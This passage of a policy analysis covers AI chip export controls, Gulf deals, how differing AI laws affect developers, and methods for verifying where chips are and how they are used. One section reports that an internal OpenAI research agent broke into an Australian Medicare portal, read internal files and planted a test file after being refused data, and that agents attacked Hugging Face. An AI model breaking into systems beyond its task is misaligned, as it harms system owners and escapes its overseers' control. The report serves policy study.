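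The stakes vary among the other three named countries. Thailand has 42 data centres and about $22.6 billion of investment in them, so its position resembles Malaysia's. Indonesia's market is far smaller, at $2.81 billion in 2025. Fedasiuk was unsure about Brazil, but suggested that its looser rules on disclosing who operates a company might explain why BIS named it. Brazil could perhaps satisfy Washington by tightening those rules, a much smaller sacrifice than turning away every Chinese customer.

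China can also make joining more expensive. In April 2026 it issued regulations that allow it to fine foreign companies or freeze their assets for helping to apply foreign laws it considers improper. Okun and Viterale, in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, recall that South Korean companies suffered after their government installed an American missile-defence system. A Malaysian operator that turns away a Chinese customer to avoid an American penalty may therefore face a Chinese one. If the expected Chinese penalty were $1 billion a year, each host in the example would need $3.5 billion in compensation instead of $2.5 billion.

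### The Gulf agreements of 2025

The United States first put pressure on the Gulf states, then offered them chips instead of threatening to withhold them. G42, an Emirati AI company, began replacing its Chinese hardware in 2023 and sold its stakes in Chinese companies after American officials raised concerns. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about three times the combined capacity of Singapore's data centres. The Emirates promised to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as their own, and to align their national-security rules with American ones, including protection against diversion. Approval of the chips took until November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed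 up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for G42 and for Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. The department's announcement described the security and reporting conditions only in general terms.

If each of those chips counts as one B300, the allowance for each company was about 1.9 billion TPP, 2.4 times what the 2025 framework would have let a middle-tier country import over three years. This was a large reward, and the licence-free status the Emirates received in 2026 increased it.

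The Gulf states also gave up less than Malaysia would. They had no large business renting computing power to Chinese companies, so they mainly promised not to start one, and American customers were waiting for most of the new capacity. The agreements therefore show that a country with few Chinese customers can be persuaded to make commitments in exchange for chips. They are weaker evidence that the same offer would persuade a country whose data centres already depend on Chinese customers. They also do not show that the commitments will last if American and Gulf interests diverge.

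### The charge of inconsistency

Dutch critics complain that the US wants ASML to give up sales to China while licensing Nvidia's. The complaint has some force, because BIS has licensed hundreds of thousands of H200s and similar chips for sale to China, and the US government takes a quarter of the proceeds. A Dutch minister who asks ASML to forgo revenue from China therefore has to explain why the US government should earn revenue from sales there.

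The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* points out that South-East Asian operators have a similar complaint about renting, because Chinese firms can still lease capacity inside the United States. In the invented example, this would make the United States the last country outside, taking the trade that all the others gave up. A host can also expect a smaller security gain, because the restricted customer still gets access to chips.

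American supporters of the controls answer that sales of ASML's lithography machines warrant a stricter rule than sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip, because a machine can make chips for many years, whereas an H200 adds a fixed amount of computing power and ages quickly. They also point out that American toolmakers already obey stricter servicing rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors, and so have been giving up business that those competitors keep. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker that the MATCH Act would also affect, earns an even larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does.

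Congress can also point out that the president, not Congress, approved the H200 sales. The same defence bill is due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. The act would make the overall policy more even-handed but still allow H200 licences.

The distinction between machines and chips is a good answer to the Dutch. It does not answer the part of the charge about renting, because a Chinese developer can do the same work on a rented chip in Virginia as on one in Johor. Washington could answer that part only by applying a comparable limit in the United States.

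### What inducement and coercion have achieved

Most of the cases combine pressure and reward. The Dutch gave in to pressure in 2019, but the 2024 controls gave them back a licensing decision that Washington had taken over. G42 cut its Chinese ties under pressure and then received investment and chips. Since access to American chips is the reward and losing it is the penalty, a government may not be able to say which one it responded to.

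Coercion has worked faster. Malaysia introduced its permit within days of a report that restrictions were coming, and Singapore offered American checks the day after the November announcement. But these are modest steps by governments that want to keep their supply, and neither amounts to a promise to turn Chinese renters away. A more open threat against the Netherlands has so far produced a lobbying campaign in Washington.

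Inducement has obtained broader promises, above all from the Emirates, and has produced national rules that do not depend on American policy staying the same. The Dutch licence rules, for example, stayed in force in January 2026 when Washington relaxed its own policy on the H200. Inducement is also slow, and Washington has to hand over things of value before it knows whether the partner will keep its word. Neither approach has yet persuaded a country to give up a large existing trade with China for long.

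Sales figures could show whether a coalition is holding if they cover all its members. ASML expects China to supply about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. This drop alone proves little because, according to IO+, two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, had already bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A better sign would be that Nikon, the Japanese maker of competing machines, did not gain the customers ASML had to refuse. For rented computing power, the equivalent sign would be that Chinese developers had to pay more in every country.

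Governments could also publish how many licences they refuse and whether another member later approved the same buyer. A refusal that costs a member's own company money is stronger evidence of commitment than a declaration. If Malaysia denied a permit to a large local operator, or the Dutch government stopped a service contract that its law allowed it to approve, each would give up income that outsiders could measure.

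## Whether differing safety rules drive developers elsewhere

Governments that put safety duties on AI developers fear losing them to other countries. If a country requires tests before release or reports of accidents, its developers may move to one that requires neither. Similarly, if Malaysia alone stops renting computing power to Chinese companies, Thailand may take the business.

Regulatory arbitrage means moving work to a place with looser rules, and AI development looks well suited to it. Developers can rent computing power abroad, their researchers can find work in many countries, and they can send a finished model across a border in minutes. Governments that expect developers to leave may also weaken their rules in advance.

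The opposite prediction is that strict rules spread abroad. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. A company must follow EU rules when it serves customers in the EU. If making a second, laxer version for everyone else would cost more than it saves, the company follows the EU rules everywhere. People in Kenya, for example, then get the same protections even if Kenya has not passed a similar law.

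### Training, selling and headquarters

A rule that covers only training inside a country is easy to avoid, because the developer can train elsewhere and then offer the model in that country. In a copyright case the English High Court decided in November 2025, Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of Stability AI's image model because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. The EU's AI Act tries to prevent this by requiring anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever the model was trained.

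A rule on selling is much harder to escape by relocating. A developer that moves its headquarters from San Francisco to Dubai must still comply with rules on sales in Germany or give up its customers there.

Where a developer is based matters most when it determines which regulator is in charge. Under EU data protection law, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment takes the lead. According to ActuIA, a court overturned an Italian regulator's €15 million fine on OpenAI on appeal in early 2026 because Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority in February 2024. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

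Whether a company applies the strict rule everywhere depends on how cheaply it can separate its markets. For example, a hypothetical developer might earn €300 million a year in the EU and have to spend €50 million to keep a separate version there.

| Rule | Cost if applied everywhere | Cost if applied only in the EU, with a separate version | Cheapest choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Safety tests on the model | €20 million | €70 million | One version |
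| No training on users' posts | €400 million | €110 million | Two versions |

The tests cost €20 million no matter how many countries use the model, so making a separate version would only add expense. The limit on users' posts costs more with each country where it applies. If the developer earned only €100 million in the EU, it would comply with the testing rule but withdraw its product over the rule on posts. In each of these cases, the developer would gain nothing by moving.

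### The rules in late 2026

The table compares laws with voluntary arrangements. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Reach abroad | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Sale in the EU; extra duties normally start at 10^25 training operations | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the largest models also tests, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Any developer that puts a model on the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
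| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework; reports of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No stated limit, but the state needs some hold over the company | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Models developed, deployed or operating in the state | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
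| Illinois, AI therapy law of 2025 | Therapy offered to people in the state | A licensed professional must provide it | Includes online services from elsewhere | $10,000 per violation |
| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Content controls; security assessment and registration for services that can influence public opinion | Authorities can block foreign services | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws |
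| United Kingdom | Voluntary agreement with a developer | Testing by the AI Security Institute | Only developers that agree | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Signature by one of six companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Only the signatories | None |

The EU has the most power over foreign developers. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. The largest fine for a company with €20 billion in annual sales would be €600 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation in California.

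Britain has general laws on matters such as data protection, but Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update!* (2026) reported in January that a year of promises had produced little binding AI legislation. The Illinois law regulates a use of AI, so a therapy service cannot avoid it by switching to a model from another country.

Most of these rules take effect when somebody offers a model to customers. The Chinese measures expressly leave out models that the public cannot use. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that models companies never release may still fall under the Act. California, however, requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. For a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny, keeping a model in-house for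 longer may therefore be easier than moving abroad.

### Withheld products

Companies sometimes keep products out of strict markets. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the British research institute GovAI, covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases to regulation. The study has not gone through formal peer review.

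The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. In June 2024, the Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training on posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram. TRT World's *Ireland forces Meta to halt AI model launch in Europe* reports that Meta then held back its assistant, arguing that it could offer only "a second-rate experience" without local information.

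Euronews (2026) lists the AI Act among the laws companies most often cite for delays, but GovAI found no strong evidence that it had caused any. The Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

Companies also have a motive to exaggerate. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that many European policymakers suspected them of slowing launches to undermine the new rules. Bill Echikson, an analyst Fortune (2025) interviewed, mainly blamed uncertainty about fines but thought a political motive was also possible. The British figures are consistent with both explanations. Britain could have fewer delays because it enforces its similar data protection law less aggressively, or because companies protesting EU rules have no reason to withhold products there.

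Most delays did not keep Europeans from using the best model. The one exception GovAI found was Claude 3 Opus, whose web version reached the EU 71 days late while it was the highest-ranked model in the world. European programmers could use it through Anthropic's programming interface from the day it was released. Delays have also become rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies withheld no publicly released model from the EU or Britain. This pattern is more consistent with companies learning to comply than with companies leaving.

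### Signs of a Brussels effect

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it. Meta refused, though it still has to obey the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no leading Chinese developer had signed.

Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* observes that Anthropic's staged release of Mythos matches what the EU guidance recommends. But Anthropic had its own reasons to keep a model with such hacking abilities from the public, so the match is poor evidence that the EU changed Anthropic's behaviour. Similarly, Amodei's September 2026 proposal for outside evaluators came a year after Europe had made much of it law, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's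 Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, but the incidents of that summer are at least as likely to explain the proposal.

Companies handle jurisdictions separately when doing so is easy. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI providers' privacy policies refer to particular places, above all the EU and certain American states. Meta's terms tell users not to upload images of people who live in Illinois or Texas unless the law allows them to consent on those people's behalf. Adding a paragraph to a privacy policy takes almost no effort, so this is weak evidence of whether companies would train a second model. A better study would compare the safety tests and safeguards for the same model in Europe and elsewhere, but nobody seems to have published one.

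The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions* cites Politico's report that "only a couple of countries" had copied the EU's AI law.

### Signs of arbitrage

The clearest case of AI testing relocating involves self-driving cars. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor had invited the company, and moved its tests there. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018.

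No well-known case shows a developer of frontier models moving to escape safety rules. Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025, but apparently to gain access to American investors and technology. There is little evidence either way, because developers rarely disclose where they train their models and the strictest duties are very new.

Copyright law may influence where developers train models more than safety rules do. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia hopes to become a second training ground for frontier models, and that companies have told the government this would require changes to copyright law. The government refused OpenAI and Anthropic an exemption. The two companies might have gone elsewhere anyway, for cheaper electricity or more chips.

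Developers can also take advantage of when rules take effect. In May 2026 the EU agreed to postpone its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027. Soares (2026) explains in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that a system on the market before the deadline may never have to comply unless its developer changes it substantially. A company with a risky hiring tool therefore has a reason to launch it before the deadline.

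Governments can come under pressure to loosen or delay rules even if no developer relocates. Shortly before the EU agreed to its delay, companies including ASML and Mistral warned that Europe risked becoming uncompetitive in AI through regulation. In Britain, Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported in 2025 that ministers had postponed a bill on compulsory model testing because they feared a backlash from Washington. A count of relocations would miss such decisions, though it is hard to separate fear of losing developers from ordinary lobbying and diplomacy.

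### The Medicare portal

Neither prediction covers harm to a country where the developer did not train, sell or test the model, as happened to Australia in 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

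The agent read internal program files and settings there, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had described the agent's contact with the institute and two other bodies as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The tabled documents cast doubt on that description of its contact with the institute.

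| Australian date, 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---:|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw | 88 |
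| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI said it spent the four weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. HeadTopics reports that Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived.

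### Which law applied

Australia's computer-crime law covers acts abroad that have results in Australia, so it could apply to the break-in. But prosecutors must show that a person intended the unauthorised access, which is difficult when a model acts outside its instructions, as the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore explained before the case became public. Prosecutors can attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, though nobody has tried that argument against OpenAI.

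HeadTopics states flatly that the agent broke no current law, which goes further than the government did. Marles said the incident raised questions about whether somebody had broken the law, and official sources told the broadcaster ABC that an offence seemed unlikely on a preliminary view, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. In November Albanese did not directly answer the question. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

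OpenAI also had no evident duty to tell Australia. Australian data breach rules mostly require the organisation that holds the data to report, and in this case that organisation was the victim. California's law applied to OpenAI, but it mainly covers incidents that kill or injure people or reveal a much greater risk of catastrophe. Reports under the law go to a state emergency office, which has no duty to warn a health agency in Canberra. The AI Act might have covered the model if Andrš's reading is right, but it would not have given Australia a right to a report.

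Australia had very little power to compel AI developers. The government dropped earlier plans for mandatory safeguards in December 2025, and IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* noted then that the country's AI Safety Institute had only an advisory role. A Senate inquiry called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026), but a committee in Sydney cannot practically force a witness in California to attend. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman declined and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised.

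Publicity and the Australian market still gave the government some influence. By the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. Both companies told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). A developer with no Australian customers would have had less reason to cooperate.

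### What Australia plans

On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. It plans a regulator that could punish companies for failing to report quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. Prosecutors would not need to prove that the developer intended the break-in. Much is still undecided. Albanese promised mandatory reporting, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government "consider" it. The bill is due in 2027.

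OpenAI could not avoid such a law by testing its agents in another country, because an agent with internet access can reach an Australian server from anywhere. OpenAI could block Australian addresses during tests, which would protect Australia but leave other countries exposed. However, Australia could punish a developer only if the developer had assets or sales within Australia's reach, or if the developer's own government helped.

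### Recognising tests and sharing reports

Under mutual recognition, one government accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted chemical safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratory followed agreed methods. They can still reach different decisions from the same data, including whether to ban a chemical.

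For AI, this would save developers from five similar examinations in five countries and give small states results they could not produce themselves. It would also make staying in a strict market cheaper, so developers would have less reason to seek looser rules elsewhere. But it would have prevented few of the delays GovAI counted, most of which arose from data protection. As with shared export licences, the weakest member of the group is also a risk to the rest. In the Medicare case, there might have been no result to share, since most laws do not require a developer to submit an internal model for outside testing. The G7 testing group that France proposed would have faced the same limit unless its members also gained access to such models.

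Shared incident reports would have helped more. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 72 hours of discovery, the email would have arrived about 26 days sooner. A named contact in each government might have saved most of the nine days the email took to reach the prime minister's office. Neither measure would have shortened the longest delay, the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the break-in.

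Reports of one incident can help uncover others. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in while reviewing past runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its transcripts after the same attack and told the Australian inquiry that it had found no similar breach of the country's government websites.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also gives developers a reason not to search their records, because they have nothing to report if they find nothing. Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time, which encourages them to disclose what they find but does not require them to search. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor agents, and a foreign government would need some way to tell whether the developer was monitoring them.

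## Whether compliance can be checked across borders

A foreign government that wants to know whether OpenAI is monitoring its agents mostly has to rely on what OpenAI says. Every view except the one that would give up denial has a similar problem. A country acting alone has to know where its exported chips are and, since November 2026, who rents them. Allied suppliers have to know the same about chips on one another's territory. An agreement with China that limited training would also require each side to know what the other's chips are computing and to confirm that the other has no hidden data centres.

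American export controls depend on officials being able to follow a chip after its sale and notice when someone diverts it or rents it to the wrong customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls provide no means of doing so. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) use their own judgement, rather than test results, to rate ten checks that governments or companies could introduce within about a year.

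| Check | What it covers | Readiness | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Location | Relatively established | Low | None |
| Signal delay | Location | New | High | None |
| Remote video inspection | Location | Relatively established | Medium | Some, for setup |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Location | Relatively established | Medium | Some |
| Surprise request to return a chip | Location | New | High | Some |
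| On-site inspection | Location | Established | High | High |
| Enhanced customer checks | User | Established | Medium | None |
| Audits of customer checks | User | Relatively established | Medium | None |
| Comparison of declared use with the customer's business | Use | Relatively established | Low | None |
| Audits of computing power supplied to cloud customers | Use | New | Medium | Some |

### Records of sales and customers

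To check documents, an auditor picks a random sample of chips and compares the licence, the invoice, the carrier's records and the warehouse's receipts. If 500 chips left the factory and the customer's warehouse recorded 400, someone has to account for the other 100. BIS already has the authority to do these checks and can see American export filings. But chips become harder to trace once they are resold, because Nvidia's chips pass through a few large distributors to many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald think document checks work mainly against offenders of low or moderate sophistication.

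A longer investigation can find much more. Pao reports that the New York Times reviewed thousands of shipping records, company documents and supply contracts to trace the exports of Aivres, the Californian subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese company. The exports included more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. But the newspaper published its findings in September 2026, more than two years after the exports began.

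Customer checks can stop a sale before it happens. Enhanced checks use software to search company filings for owners or partners on a blacklist. A seller can also ask whether the order fits the buyer's business. That question would have been useful in the case of the drinks company that reportedly supplied the servers Moonshot rented in Qingyang. Neither check shows what a buyer does with the chips later.

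Auditors could check rented computing power by comparing a cloud company's records of what it supplied to each customer with the threshold in the November rule. They would catch an operator that understated a Chinese customer's share, but could easily miss a customer who rented through a local firm. No system yet exists for accrediting such auditors.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the control on renting chips a stronger legal basis by adding remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department may license under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by early December. The AI Overwatch Act's provisions on remote access may become law first. Nvidia says it supports legislation to authorise the November rule. A statute would help BIS if an operator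 challenged the rule in court, but it would not help the agency find out who was using a chip.

### Satellites and electricity meters

A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs about 70 megawatts for the chips alone. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment and substations of a site that large, often during construction. The American licensing threshold is 758 H100s, which need only about half a megawatt and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

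Electricity use can show whether a declared site is doing what its operator claims. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s, the chips should draw about 7 megawatts at full load, before cooling. A meter that shows 3 megawatts for months suggests that many chips are idle or missing, and an inspector should visit. Malaysia's planned disclosure rules would allow this comparison. A reading of 7 megawatts would not show who was using the chips or for what.

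Cameras and meters that could help check compliance already exist, but a foreign government needs the host country's help to get the meter readings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks.

### Timing a reply

A location check by signal delay starts with a trusted server in a known place. The server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, usually because the chip holds a secret key, and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction:

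maximum distance = ½ × 10 ms × 300 km/ms = 1,500 km

Run from a server in Singapore, this check would rule out the chip being in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, or on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away. It would not show whether the chip was in Singapore, Johor or Jakarta.

Real networks give a looser bound because light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours, and routers and the chip itself need time to respond. Suppose a chip is 300 km from the server along 500 km of cable. The round trip through the cable takes 5 milliseconds, and the equipment adds perhaps 2 more. The total of 7 milliseconds proves only that the chip is within 1,050 km of the server.

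Using the speed of light in fibre reduces that radius to 700 km, if the whole route is fibre. Measuring from several servers narrows the area further, since the chip must be where all their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that satellite links might make the measurements more accurate and secure.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested the method on rented chips, using the speed of signals in fibre. For a B200, 169 measuring points around the world sent signals to the machine. The closest point got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which alone put the chip within 79 km of that point. Alpay and Alpay discarded one physically impossible result, and the others together placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre. For an older V100, whose nearest reliable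 point was farther away, the result was 270 km. In both cases, the measurements ruled out all 11 false locations.

Another of their tests measured the delay between a machine in Sofia and 30 public reference points. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the test could not rule out Reykjavik. The difference suggests that accuracy depends heavily on having measuring points near the chip. This would matter most close to a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to show that a chip was on the Vietnamese side.

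A slow reply does not show that a chip has moved, since the line may be congested. Chips in a crate or a warehouse do not reply at all. A useful rule would therefore require regular fast replies and treat a long silence as a reason to inspect the site. The method also locates the chip but does not identify the customer using it.

The server also has to know which chip replied. Alpay and Alpay tried to identify chips without a built-in key by measuring tiny differences in how long their parts take to read memory. Their software told two chips apart with 100% accuracy, but the chips were different Nvidia products. A regulator would need to distinguish thousands of chips of the same model, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that.

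### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia has built some of the tools for such checks into Fleet Intelligence, a program for managing data centres that it announced in December 2025. Operators install the program on their servers, and it sends readings from the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that on Blackwell and newer chips, the program can also use cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine. It cannot switch a chip off.

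Nvidia's software for monitoring the location of its AI GPUs was voluntary at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to take part. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring companies in South-East Asia to use it if they wanted official partner status. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data.

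On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States and promised physical checks after delivery. It said the program already covered more than 100,000 chips, but Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000. Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would establish a chip's location during an audit. It also did not disclose any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

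### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require such checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports that congressional leaders have since agreed to add it to the defence bill with few changes, but it was not yet law in early December.

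The committee's version would let the Commerce Department choose among methods such as regular on-site audits, legal statements from companies and location signals, so it does not require trackers, despite its reputation as a tracking law. Companies could count some of their existing security practices toward compliance, and the department could waive parts of the law if they threatened American competitiveness.

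Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version would give the department a year, instead of the original 180 days, to require a first set of checks. The department would then study stronger checks, which might not become compulsory until four years after the law passed. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. The objection is reasonable, since an operator that knows the date can prepare, but the department could still choose to order random audits.

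The cost to the government looks small. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees to write rules, process licences and report to Congress, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. A large inspection programme abroad would presumably cost far more.

The bill could also benefit allies. The original text of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggested that better detection could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to international partners. A Malaysian operator that could prove where its chips were would have a better case for a quick licence.

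### Objections from the industry and from China

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who supports the bill, recalled that Nvidia representatives privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

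Nvidia's 30 November requirement makes it hard to argue that no location check can work. The association can still argue that nobody has tested one across millions of chips, where even rare errors would cause trouble. Trade groups want that test done before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a catch-22 because companies have little reason to install the checks everywhere until a law requires them. The fund also reports working prototypes on the H100.

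Security is the more serious objection. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and argued that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a target. Beijing had a commercial motive, because suspicion of the H20 helped Chinese chipmakers. But any government might worry about a chip that reports to a foreign company, and the United States would be unlikely to accept Chinese trackers in its data centres.

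A location signal needs far less access than a kill switch. Fleet Intelligence only reads data, and customers can inspect its published code. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the bill that would forbid features that weaken a chip's cybersecurity or disable it without due process. But Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the licence would be checked before the chip could connect. That proposal would make China's suspicion easier to defend, even if Congress never passed it.

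### Inspectors and informants

An on-site inspector can check that chips are present and working. She does not have to look at every one. If she chooses serial numbers at random from a complete list and a share m of the chips is missing, the chance that a sample of n reveals at least one gap is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, an inspector needs to check a random sample of 59 if 5% of the chips are missing, or 299 if 1% are missing.

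It is hard to get a list of the chips an inspector should find. BIS knows from export filings how many chips a company has received over the years, but not how many should be in a particular building today. Only certain approved data centres have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Inspectors can also be deceived. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels, so inspectors have to test the machines as well as read the serial numbers.

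It matters who counts the chips. Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, but Nvidia was judging its own customer. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit independent auditors, because the agency has too few staff and outdated technology. Auditors would still need the operator's permission to enter, and possibly the host government's.

Employees may notice violations that inspectors miss. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible tip. The House had not yet voted on the bill at the time. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but think their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An informant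 in a secret Chinese government project would risk far more than one at a Malaysian data centre.

### What the chips compute

None of these checks shows whether a cluster is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. Baker and colleagues describe technical ways to find out for projects that use thousands of chips for months. A chip could keep a protected record of its work, and a separate device could monitor the data passing between chips. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run on a computer both sides trust and check whether the results match.

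Repeating part of a run shows that the declared work took place, but inspectors also have to check that the site did no other work. They can estimate from power use how much computing the site performed and subtract the declared work. At 40% of peak speed, a site with 10,000 H100s performs about 10^25 operations in 30 days. MIRI's proposed limit for a single training run is 10^24, so an error of 10% of the site's total would be as large as a forbidden run, though a higher limit would be easier to check.

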